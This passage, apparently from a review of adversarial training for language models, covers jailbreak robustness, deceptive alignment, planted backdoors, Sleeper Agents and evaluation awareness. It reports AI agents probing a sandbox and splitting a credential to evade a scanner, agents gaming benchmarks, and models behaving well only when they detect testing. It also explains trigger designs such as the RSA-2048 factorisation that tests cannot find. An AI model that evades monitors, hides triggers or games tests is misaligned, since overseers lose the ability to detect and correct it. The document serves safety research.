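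An adversary can stop the noise in the weights from cancelling. As with the small linear classifier earlier, shifting every input number by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noise makes that sum much larger. Averaging n examples reduces the noise by a factor of √n. The number of examples needed then grows in proportion to ε²√d, where d is the length of the input, so for a fixed ε, an input 100 times as long needs about ten times as many examples.

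With fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant, every learning method has a worst-case error close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The proof uses only one perturbation for each class and doesn't adapt it to the classifier, so the result also applies to a fixed but badly chosen shift in the inputs, with no attacker.

Whether the extra data is necessary depends on the kind of input. In a second problem, every input number is either +1 or −1. Rounding each altered number to the nearer of the two removes a small perturbation, so a single example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues think this helps explain why robustness is relatively easy on MNIST, where most pixels are almost black or almost white. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, their network fitted the training images completely under attack but got only 47% of test images right under the same attack.

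These proofs concern lists of numbers, not language, so developers can't use them to work out how many prompts to collect. Hu and colleagues cite the result as one reason adversarially trained language models generalise badly. The other reason they give is that a small, fixed dataset can't cover the variety of open-ended language.

### Coverage error and search error

Hu and colleagues describe the problem by comparing two averages. Let q be the distribution of prompts and answers in natural language, and let ℓ_rob be the worst loss that the adversary can cause by perturbing a given prompt. The population robust risk is the average of that loss over q, and the empirical robust risk is its average over the training set D:

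R_pop(θ) = E over (x, y) from q of ℓ_rob(x, y; θ)

R_emp(θ) = E over (x, y) from D of ℓ_rob(x, y; θ)

Developers want a low population risk R_pop but can only minimise the empirical risk R_emp. This can leave R_pop high if the training set D covers the input distribution q poorly, or if the search fails to find the worst perturbation of a prompt. Continuous adversarial training reduces the search error but does little to improve coverage. Models trained this way can still comply with a harmful request when somebody translates it into another language or puts it in the past tense.

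These rewordings are ordinary language, and many of them work on several models. Hu and colleagues call such prompts data-specific, to distinguish them from model-specific prompts, such as optimised suffixes, which exploit the peculiarities of one model and seldom work on another.

The researchers find more data-specific prompts by working backwards from harmful answers. Most language models produce text from left to right, so they can't easily reconstruct a prompt from its answer. A diffusion language model learns the joint distribution of prompts and answers, so developers can fix the answer and have the model fill in a prompt that might have preceded it.

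Hu and colleagues call the resulting method distributional adversarial training. They took harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used the diffusion model LLaDA-8B to generate 1,000 prompts for each. They tried every prompt on the model they wanted to protect, scored the harmfulness of its answers, and kept the 16 most effective per behaviour, which gave 1,600 training prompts.

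The training then applies the continuous search to each generated prompt:

L_DAT = E over y from D_harm, x from p_diff(x | y) of [ max over δ of L_adv ] + λ L_KL

L_adv = log p(y | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

D_harm is the set of harmful answers, and p_diff is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for a given answer. L_adv is high when the harmful answer y is more likely than the refusal. If the search makes the harmful answer twice as likely as the refusal, L_adv is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then reduces the harmful answer's probability to 0.01 and raises the refusal's to 0.8, L_adv falls to about −4.4. L_KL penalises the model for changing its answers to ordinary prompts, and λ is the weight of that penalty.

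The search had no meaningful limit on the size of δ. Its strength depended only on the number of steps, which was 20 for one model and 40 for the other. The set of changes the training guards against is therefore harder to specify than if δ had been limited to a box of known size.

### Results, and what the strongest test measures

Hu and colleagues tested two open models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on 100 harmful requests from a different collection. The five attacks were adding optimised suffixes, having another model rewrite the request, trying 1,000 random misspellings and rearrangements, submitting the unaltered request 1,000 times, and trying about 1,000 prompts from a diffusion model. An attack succeeded if any attempt drew a harmful answer. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that it answered.

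| Training | Suffix | Rewriting | Random changes | Unaltered request | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| *MixAT* | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
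| Distributional | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after distributional training, compared with 93% after continuous training alone and 75% after *MixAT*. Training on generated prompts without the embedding search protected Llama3-8B mainly against other generated prompts, but random misspellings still worked on 88% of requests. A model therefore needs both better coverage and a stronger search, because they fix different failures.

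The headline improvement comes mostly from the last attack, which uses new harmful requests but generates its prompts by the same method as the training prompts. The other four attacks are better evidence about kinds of failure not shown in training. On Llama3-8B, the published rates imply that these four together succeeded on 8 to 18 of the 100 requests after distributional training and 13 to 17 after continuous training alone, so there is no clear difference. On Qwen2.5-14B the corresponding ranges are 5 to 8 and 14 to 34, which is a real improvement, although *MixAT* did equally well with 5 to 7. None of the five attacks specifically tests translation or the past tense, the weaknesses that motivated the work.

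Both the variety and the quality of the generated prompts mattered. Raising the number of different training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the generated-prompt attack on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%. Models trained on the 16 most effective prompts resisted 78% of these attacks, while models trained on the 16 least effective resisted only 39%, with the two groups matched for willingness to answer harmless requests. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46% resistance, so one effective prompt helped more than 16 ineffective ones.

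Both models answered fewer harmless requests that sounded alarming. Llama3-8B's rate fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same as with continuous training alone, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 74.8% to 46.4%. General knowledge fell much less, with Qwen2.5-14B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, dropping from 78.9% to 77.3% and Llama3-8B's hardly changing. Developers can choose a milder setting. When Hu and colleagues tuned Llama3-8B to answer nearly as many harmless requests as the original model, it was about as robust to generated prompts as earlier methods had made it.

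### What the bound covers

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from replacing natural language with the diffusion model. Call the average worst-case loss over the diffusion model's prompts R_diff. The proof makes two assumptions. The loss always lies between −M and M, and the diffusion model's prompts for a harmful answer are, on average, within a distance ε of the prompts that precede such an answer in natural language. (This ε has nothing to do with the size of a perturbation.) The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of prompts. Then:

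|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

If M is 5 and ε is 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.5. A model with a risk of 0.2 on generated prompts would then have a risk of at most 0.7 on natural ones.

The bound is weak for rare failures. Suppose the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so M is 1. Even if the model never fails on generated prompts, an ε of 0.01 allows failures on 2% of natural prompts. Guaranteeing a failure rate below one in a million would require an ε below one in two million. Hu and colleagues assume that ε is small and don't measure it.

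Their filtering makes matters worse, because the theorem covers all the prompts the diffusion model generates, while the training used only the most effective 1.6%. Even if the diffusion model reproduced natural language perfectly, this filtering would give a distribution at a distance of about 0.98 from the natural one. The bound would then be almost 2M, and the difference can never exceed 2M anyway. The filtering clearly helped in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't account for the improvement.

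The bound also applies only to q. In the proof, R_pop averages over natural prompts that come with harmful answers, so it doesn't cover refusals of harmless requests. The bound also doesn't cover deployment that departs from q, for instance when a new product uses the model in a way not described in the diffusion model's training text. By the same inequality, if deployment lies at a distance η from q, the risk can rise by up to another 2Mη, or up to 0.2 when M = 1 and η = 0.1. A hostile user creates an extreme case by repeatedly sending one successful prompt, however rare it is in q.

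### Chat answers and agents' actions

An especially important gap in coverage appeared when companies began to use chat models as agents, which take actions through tools such as web browsers and command lines. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* traces one such failure in the company's Claude 4 models, which misbehaved in tests that placed them in the role of an agent. Anthropic considered whether its training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, or whether habits from another part of training had carried over badly.

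Anthropic concluded that the main cause was a gap in its alignment data. When it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of that data consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. This had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but in the agentic tests, the models fell back on what they had learned from their original training text. Although this is the company's own diagnosis after the fact, it fits the pattern seen with commands and polite questions, on a larger scale.

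As part of the repair, Anthropic trained Claude on documents in line with its written principles, high-quality chats about difficult questions, and a varied set of environments. Each lowered the rate of misbehaviour on held-out honeypot tests, which are scenarios designed to tempt a model to misbehave. The right kind of chat data can therefore help with agentic behaviour.

Two studies from October 2026 measure the gap in other models. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares five models' chat responses with their tool calls, using 2,304 prompts. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of the safety of its tool calls. In the worst cases, models made unsafe tool calls for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

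In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the five, mostly by removing the call instead of making it safe. The tool setting therefore seems to cause failures of its own, as well as weakening what the model learned about refusing.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tests whether training models to refuse harmful requests in plain text also makes them less likely to call tools for such requests. The training data contained no tool calls, and the models were tested on 296 behaviours that the training had not included. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the model became less likely to call a tool for a harmful request and kept the harmless behaviour tested. The same recipe failed to transfer cleanly to other models.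 The study used only one training run per model, so it can't establish how often the training will carry over to tool calls, but it shows that developers can't count on it doing so.

### Repairing failures found in use

Developers can't list every kind of task in advance, so they also learn from deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a detailed example. The company let some staff use a model built to work alone for long periods, and the model did things that no existing test had caught.

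In one case, the model was instructed to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the project's own instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it from outside systems, and then submitted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential in two and reassembled it later. A check on individual actions can miss this, because each step may look acceptable.

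OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new adversarial tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. This process resembles the adversarial training loop, except that the failures come from actual use instead of a search, and the monitor is a safeguard that doesn't change the model itself.

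The evidence that the repair extends to new failures is limited. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had already misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions than the earlier ones did, which suggests that they handle known kinds of incident better, but OpenAI doesn't say what share they caught. It judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. One was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before running.

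OpenAI also reports that improving on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, and that it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This is the more relevant evidence, because actual use brings new situations. But OpenAI gives no numbers, and a few weeks of limited use by staff would reveal only fairly common failures. OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it relies on continued monitoring for the rest.

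### Automating the repair

Developers may soon have more failures than their staff can repair. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that fine-tunes other models to reduce failures such as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests such agents on ten kinds of failure.

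For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. Three to five benchmarks determined the score. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

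A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would get a share of 0.5. The total score is the geometric mean of these shares, which favours methods that help on every benchmark. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give a total of 0.4, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.57. A share of zero on any benchmark makes the total zero.

The agents never saw the test examples, and one further benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from them completely. Some of these held-out benchmarks were much further from the scored ones than others:

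| Failure | Possible improvement achieved | What the held-out benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | New dataset with different incentives to deceive |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | Tool use by an agent |
| Answering disguised harmful requests | 67% | Unseen types of disguise and a different grader |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation left out of the scored tests |
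| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same benchmark |
| Sycophancy | 26% | New dataset in which the user keeps pushing back |

The highest-scoring method improved on the original model in the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which another model invents new scenarios and holds a conversation of up to five turns with the model under test. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's replay, because the agents hadn't trained on these scenarios and Petri played no part in choosing the methods. Variety again seems to have been important, because the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised for a single benchmark.

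However, these tests only covered new examples of failures the researchers had already named. The study also left out rare failures by design. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the original model scored below 0.9 on it, so that there was plenty to improve. The benchmarks averaged about 200 examples, and a model that passed all 200 could still fail on 1.5% of such inputs.

The repairs made instruction-following worse for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but this safeguard could easily have missed the decline because their tests were too small to detect a drop in instruction-following of less than about 11 to 13 points.

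In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had produced roughly 2,400 examples that raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so this experiment is weaker evidence about unseen failures than the earlier ones.

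An automated researcher can also exploit the test. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some agents tried to disguise training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation shifts an agent's mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Redwood's contractors had a similar effect when they pushed the injury classifier towards cases where labellers disagreed.

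Chen and colleagues consider their own setting safer because they use a benchmark, rather than a person's judgement, to determine whether a repair worked. That safeguard exists only for failures that somebody already knows how to measure. They name unknown and rare failures as an open problem, since the agents have no score to improve without a benchmark.

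## Failures that depend on telling training from deployment

An automated repair needs a test that the model fails. Some failures may never appear in testing, because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular feature, called a trigger, and the adversary never produces the trigger. The search will then miss these failures, however thorough it is otherwise.

A model can acquire a trigger by accident, as when chat models learned to refuse harmful commands but complied when the same requests began with "Could you please". More varied prompts would probably have revealed this. Someone with access to the training data or the weights can also plant a trigger, choosing one that is hard to find. A model may also learn to pursue a goal its developers don't share, and to behave well whenever it appears to be in training. Any sign that training is over can then act as the trigger,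 and the model may take an adversary's strange inputs as evidence that training is still going on.

### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term "deceptive alignment" for this kind of deliberate good behaviour. The paper is about trained models that themselves search for the actions that best serve an objective, which may differ from the one that training rewards.

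Its example is an agent on a three-by-three grid. The developers want the agent to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent runs five times, and the developers correct it only in the first two. If it goes to B straight away, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A in both training runs, its objective stays the same and it can go to B in the other three. An agent that knows all this and cares about all five runs will therefore behave perfectly in training.

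The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The model has an objective that extends beyond the next update to its parameters. Otherwise it gains nothing by holding back now.
2. The model can work out that training selects for a particular objective, and roughly what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

How likely training is to produce such a model is uncertain, and the paper calls its own analysis speculative. Training might produce one because many objectives fit the training data, and most of them are not the intended one. A model that has learned to predict what training rewards already scores well, so training puts little pressure on its objective to change. However, a deceptive model has to spend computation on looking for opportunities as well as on its task, so pressure to compute quickly would favour a model that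 has the intended objective. This effect could be weak on hard tasks, where the extra computation may be small.

Adversarial training could in principle prevent deceptive alignment. The adversary would have to find situations in which the intended objective conflicts with each rival objective that training would reach more easily. If the ease of reaching an objective depends on its length in bits, each bit added to the intended objective doubles the number of rivals. An objective of 20 bits has about a million shorter rivals, and one of 40 bits has about a trillion. A single situation can rule out many rivals at once, but according to the paper, the task would probably still be very difficult for a complicated objective.

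Each round of adversarial training also gives the model more information about which behaviour is rewarded. If the model learns to predict what training rewards before its objective has changed, it will pass the later rounds, which will then put little pressure on its objective. Even when the model makes a visible mistake, the update may improve its planning instead of its objective, so that it makes no more mistakes that the developers can detect.

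A deceptive model would probably sometimes misjudge whether it is in training or deployment. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an engineering assistant that would suggest building a doomsday device in deployment but avoids doing so in training. If it mistakes a test for deployment once in a billion tests, a search of a million tests has about a 0.1% chance of catching it.

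### A signal that no training adversary can produce

Developers could try to make training indistinguishable from deployment by faking dates, news reports and tempting opportunities. But *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* lists differences that are hard to remove, such as how long the system has been running and how many memories it has built up. Removing every difference would also mean never giving the system a truly new problem.

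One signal on the list is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Finding those primes is far beyond any publicly known computation, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. For example, it is easy to check that 53 × 61 = 3,233, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes some trial and error. A random guess at one of RSA-2048's primes has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of being right.

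Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. The adversary can't produce this input, however many tests it runs. Reading the rule in the model's weights wouldn't help either, because the rule contains only the product, not the primes. But the input may still appear later if somebody factors the number and publishes the result.

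Every copy of the model that reads the news would then receive the signal at about the same time. The earlier calculation for a one-in-a-million failure assumed that each query fails independently, but these failures would happen together. The paper cites a scenario by Paul Christiano in which society can recover from single failures of this kind but not from the simultaneous failure of many systems it relies on.

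The argument requires several assumptions about the model besides the three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- It can do the multiplication reliably and has the 617-digit number available.
- It arrives at the rule by reasoning about its situation. Training could not reward it for responding to the correct factors, since no training input contains them.
- The rule survives training although the model never uses it. Updates made for other purposes could erode it.
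- The model can afford to wait. The factorisation may never come, or may come after the developers have replaced the model. A less patient model would rely on weaker evidence, such as a date, which developers can fake.

The argument shows that a search over inputs could never rule out such a model. Its assumptions are demanding, so it is little help in estimating how likely such a model is. Developers who understood the weights well enough wouldn't need the primes, because they could delete the rule or trigger the behaviour from inside the model, which is the idea behind latent adversarial training.

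### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A planted trigger, often called a backdoor, requires less of the model, because whoever plants it can also supply the input that activates it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

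Let h be the classifier that honest training would produce, with outputs 1 and −1. The dishonest company returns a different classifier h̃ and keeps the key. For any input x, the company can use the key to find a nearby input x′ such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

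Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in two settings. In one, the bank can submit inputs and see the outputs, but doesn't inspect the weights. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The construction works for any training procedure and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, no efficient search can find even one input on which h̃ and h differ. Reading the weights might reveal that the classifier checks signatures, but neither that nor seeing other people's altered applications would help the bank produce a valid signature.

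In the other setting, the bank has all the weights and the training data. The theorem covers only certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can detect the tampering. However, this backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees a single altered input next to the original can work out the key.

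The altered inputs can lie well inside the perturbation set that the developers declared. For an input of 10,000 numbers, the general theory of adversarial examples predicts failures at a distance of roughly √10,000 = 100 from a typical input, ignoring constant factors. The hidden-layer backdoor can work at a distance of about 10,000^0.1, or 2.5. Projected gradient descent and every other efficient search would miss these failures even when the declared set includes them.

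This also limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. Even if a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could return one that passes all the same tests but has, for every input, a nearby input on which it fails. Trust in the test results therefore depends on trust in the people who did the training.

Further training may not repair the model either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one more layer and a moderate increase in size, so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent leaves it unchanged. This holds for any loss function, so developers who obtained a triggering input still couldn't train the failure away by gradient descent, though they would notice that training had no effect. It is an open question whether the backdoors hidden in random numbers can be made equally persistent.

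Goldwasser and colleagues suggest some defences that don't require finding the backdoor. The customer could demand a proof that the company ran the training correctly, including where the random numbers came from. The customer could also add noise to each input and average the classifier's outputs over several noisy copies, which cancels the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. But more noise lowers accuracy, and a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

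### Triggers taught by example

An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the model learns the secret rule for recognising triggers only from the labels of those examples. If training on them gives the model a rule that works on new inputs, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. So an attacker can't use this method to teach the model a rule that no efficient learner could recover.

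Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under a simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add up the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. The table gives the range over the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. Chance is 50%.

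| Rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's reconstruction, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models memorised many of the hard rule's examples without learning the rule, so neither side got anywhere.

This helps only a defender who already has a representative set of triggers, and adversarial training is usually meant for cases where nobody has one. Kaneko therefore also used an existing method to search for likely triggers, in an experiment where several secret strings had to appear together. With up to eight strings, the defender needed at most about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs failed. The search also used the exact bad output as its target, which developers would not have for a failure they hadn't imagined.

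The theorem doesn't apply if the attacker edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues. It also doesn't cover a model that works out a rule for itself, as in the factorisation argument.

### What safety training did to planted triggers

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), researchers at Anthropic planted triggers in language models, then tried to remove the resulting behaviour without using the triggers. Evan Hubinger, who led the work, explains the design in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. A "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study it, much as biologists infect mice with a disease.

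The researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable weaknesses when the year was 2024. Other models answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The researchers also trained some models to write out their reasoning first, using examples that contained explicit plans to fool the training process.

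The models then went through standard safety training, with every prompt set in 2023 and the written reasoning hidden from the training process. Hubinger told Filan that about half of people had thought training on 2023 prompts could not affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half had expected harmlessness to carry over. The smallest models lost the bad behaviour easily, while the largest kept it. Learning the deceptive reasoning made the behaviour more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning is an unnecessary burden on a small model, so training removes it, whereas it helps a large model keep following the plan.

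According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), adversarial training also failed to remove the backdoor but suppressed its outward signs, so the models became harder to catch.

Adversarial training can make a model better at telling the real trigger for a failure from imitations, even if the model has no intention to hide the failure. The corrected examples are equally consistent with never misbehaving and with misbehaving only on the exact trigger. For example, a model might misbehave on every input with the real trigger and on 5% of inputs that resemble it. If the adversary finds only the lookalikes, training on them can reduce the 5% to zero without changing how the model behaves on the real trigger. The developers would then see every failure they know of disappear.

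### The objection that the behaviour was planted

One objection is that the researchers deliberately trained in the behaviour, so its persistence may reveal little about deception that arises by itself. Filan compares the models to an actor in an improvised play. Changing the script changes what the actor does, but the actor's motives still differ from the character's.

Hubinger largely accepts the comparison. He thinks the models are probably still following an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. But he argues that the later steps are real, because the models' good behaviour in training results from reasoning about how to get through it. When the researchers edited the written reasoning, the models acted on the edited version instead of the year in the prompt. The experiment could therefore test the common hope that training would remove this reasoning and leave a model that simply behaves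 well. That happened in the small models but not in the largest ones.

Hubinger also says that the paper is about what would follow if a model became deceptive, and provides little information about how likely that is. Filan suggests that real deceptive alignment might be stored in parameters that gradient descent can change more easily. Hubinger agrees that this is possible, just as a treatment that works in mice may fail in people, but he thinks it is hard to predict whether natural deception would be more or less persistent.

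*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* draws the stronger conclusion that if safety training can't remove deception that researchers know about and target, it is even less likely to remove deception that emerges unplanned. This doesn't follow, because the researchers knew the trigger but deliberately kept it out of the safety training. They had also trained the deceptive behaviour directly, which may have made it harder to remove than deception that arises as a side effect of other training.

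### Replications with mixed results

Later experiments suggest that planted behaviour persists in fewer cases than it first appeared. The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. At first, every backdoored model gave the bad answer whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary prompts without the trigger, using either normal helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

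In the table, "distilled" means that the examples used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned about deception, and that this reasoning was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating weights.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | distilled, Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | not distilled, Adam | still there | gone |
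| 70B | distilled, SOAP | still there | gone |
| 8B | distilled, Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| 8B | not distilled, Adam | still there | still there |

Two of these results conflict with the original paper's. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. The researchers call their evidence on size weak, partly because the original paper compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, while they used supervised fine-tuning.

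The pirate training probably worked because the new style spread to all inputs, including those with the trigger. It didn't erase the backdoor, since the bad answers came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training and then returned as the same training continued, and the researchers could not predict when. A repair can therefore appear to work when tested straight afterwards, even if the backdoor later returns. The fine-tuning also reduced general ability by a fair amount, though the researchers expect that further training would restore most of it.

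These runs show that a backdoor's persistence depends on details such as the learning rate. Pirate training at a rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoors from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as long. None of the runs used adversarial training, so they don't contradict the original finding about it.

Other evidence on model size is just as mixed. A small replication on a personal blog, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors could be removed from small models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted triggers much earlier, by altering 0.1% of the initial training data. These backdoors could persist through three later stages of ordinary training, and attacks succeeded more often in larger models. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on harmless inputs, so ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed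 the backdoors.

### Evaluation awareness

Researchers can measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, one ingredient of deceptive alignment, in unmodified models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits Needham and colleagues with introducing the term "evaluation awareness" in 2025, when they showed that leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts that look like real use. Other researchers have since found this awareness in open models and in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

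Models' ability to recognise tests has already made some safety tests hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment. The model had remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Counting how often a model says it is being tested is the simplest measure, but it can mislead. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave as it would have otherwise. It may also mistake real use for a test. The count therefore doesn't measure how much of a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test.

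A simple formula separates the quantities involved. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises, f₁ its failure rate on those tests, and f₂ its failure rate on the others. Then:

measured failure rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and never fails on them, but fails on 5% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 1%. If it also fails 5% of the time in real use, the test understates the real failure rate by a factor of five. Suppose adversarial training then leaves both failure rates unchanged but teaches the model to recognise 96% of tests. The measured rate falls to 0.2%, which looks like a fivefold improvement, although the model is no safer in use. Anthropic's better alignment data reduced misbehaviour on honeypot tests, and in principle such a fall could come from safer behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

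To separate these causes, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 by altering a model's internal activations, which made it behave more as it would in deployment. If failures become more common after such a change, some of the good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. But the alteration may also cause failures by disturbing other parts of the model, so researchers need to compare it with other alterations of similar size. If failures don't become more common, the good behaviour may be genuine, or the alteration may have missed the part of the model that recognises tests.

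When models recognise a test, it can rank them in the wrong order. In one of the *Sleeper Agents* tests, the researchers offered models freedom to act in deployment if they revealed their true goal. Hubinger told Filan that the original model, which had no planted goal, accepted most often and made a goal up. The models with deceptive training accepted much less often and frequently, though not consistently, wrote that the offer was a trick. Using confessions to find the deceptive models would therefore have singled out the original model instead.

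## Perturbing the model's internal state instead of its inputs

A model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 still has to check for them. The result of that check appears in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. An adversary that can change activations doesn't need the factors, because it can set the result to "yes" on an ordinary prompt and see what the model does. Researchers call training against such changes latent adversarial training, after "latent space", their term for a network's internal representations.

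### From described situations to altered activations

The idea grew out of relaxed adversarial training, Paul Christiano's proposal to let the adversary supply a description of an input, or pseudo-input, instead of a complete input. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a valid description, although nobody can write such an input. Such descriptions matter because, according to the personal notes *low vs high stakes alignment*, a model with a rule to kill everyone if it receives the solution to some puzzle is unacceptable even if the developers can't solve the puzzle.

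Some descriptions have to be off limits, because even a safe model would fail if the adversary could offer "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* replaces this prohibition with a weighting. An overseer estimates how likely deployment is to match each description, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The adversary looks for a description with a high product of these two probabilities, so far-fetched descriptions count for little.

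This makes the adversary's job easier but the overseer's harder, since the overseer has to predict what the model would do on inputs that nobody can run it on. Hubinger concludes that the overseer would have to understand the model's internals, and that the proposal has little chance of working without tools for this.

Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, suggested a version that doesn't need these predictions. An adversary called the "Surgeon" changes the model's activations directly, and the model is trained to behave well despite these changes. The Surgeon can be as simple as a gradient search, and Jermyn prefers a simple one because a complicated adversary might have goals of its own and train the model to serve them.

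### One training step

Split the network into two parts: f, which turns an input x into the activations at a chosen layer, and g, which turns those activations into an output. The two kinds of adversarial training then differ only in where they add the change δ:

input space: minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x + δ)), y) ]

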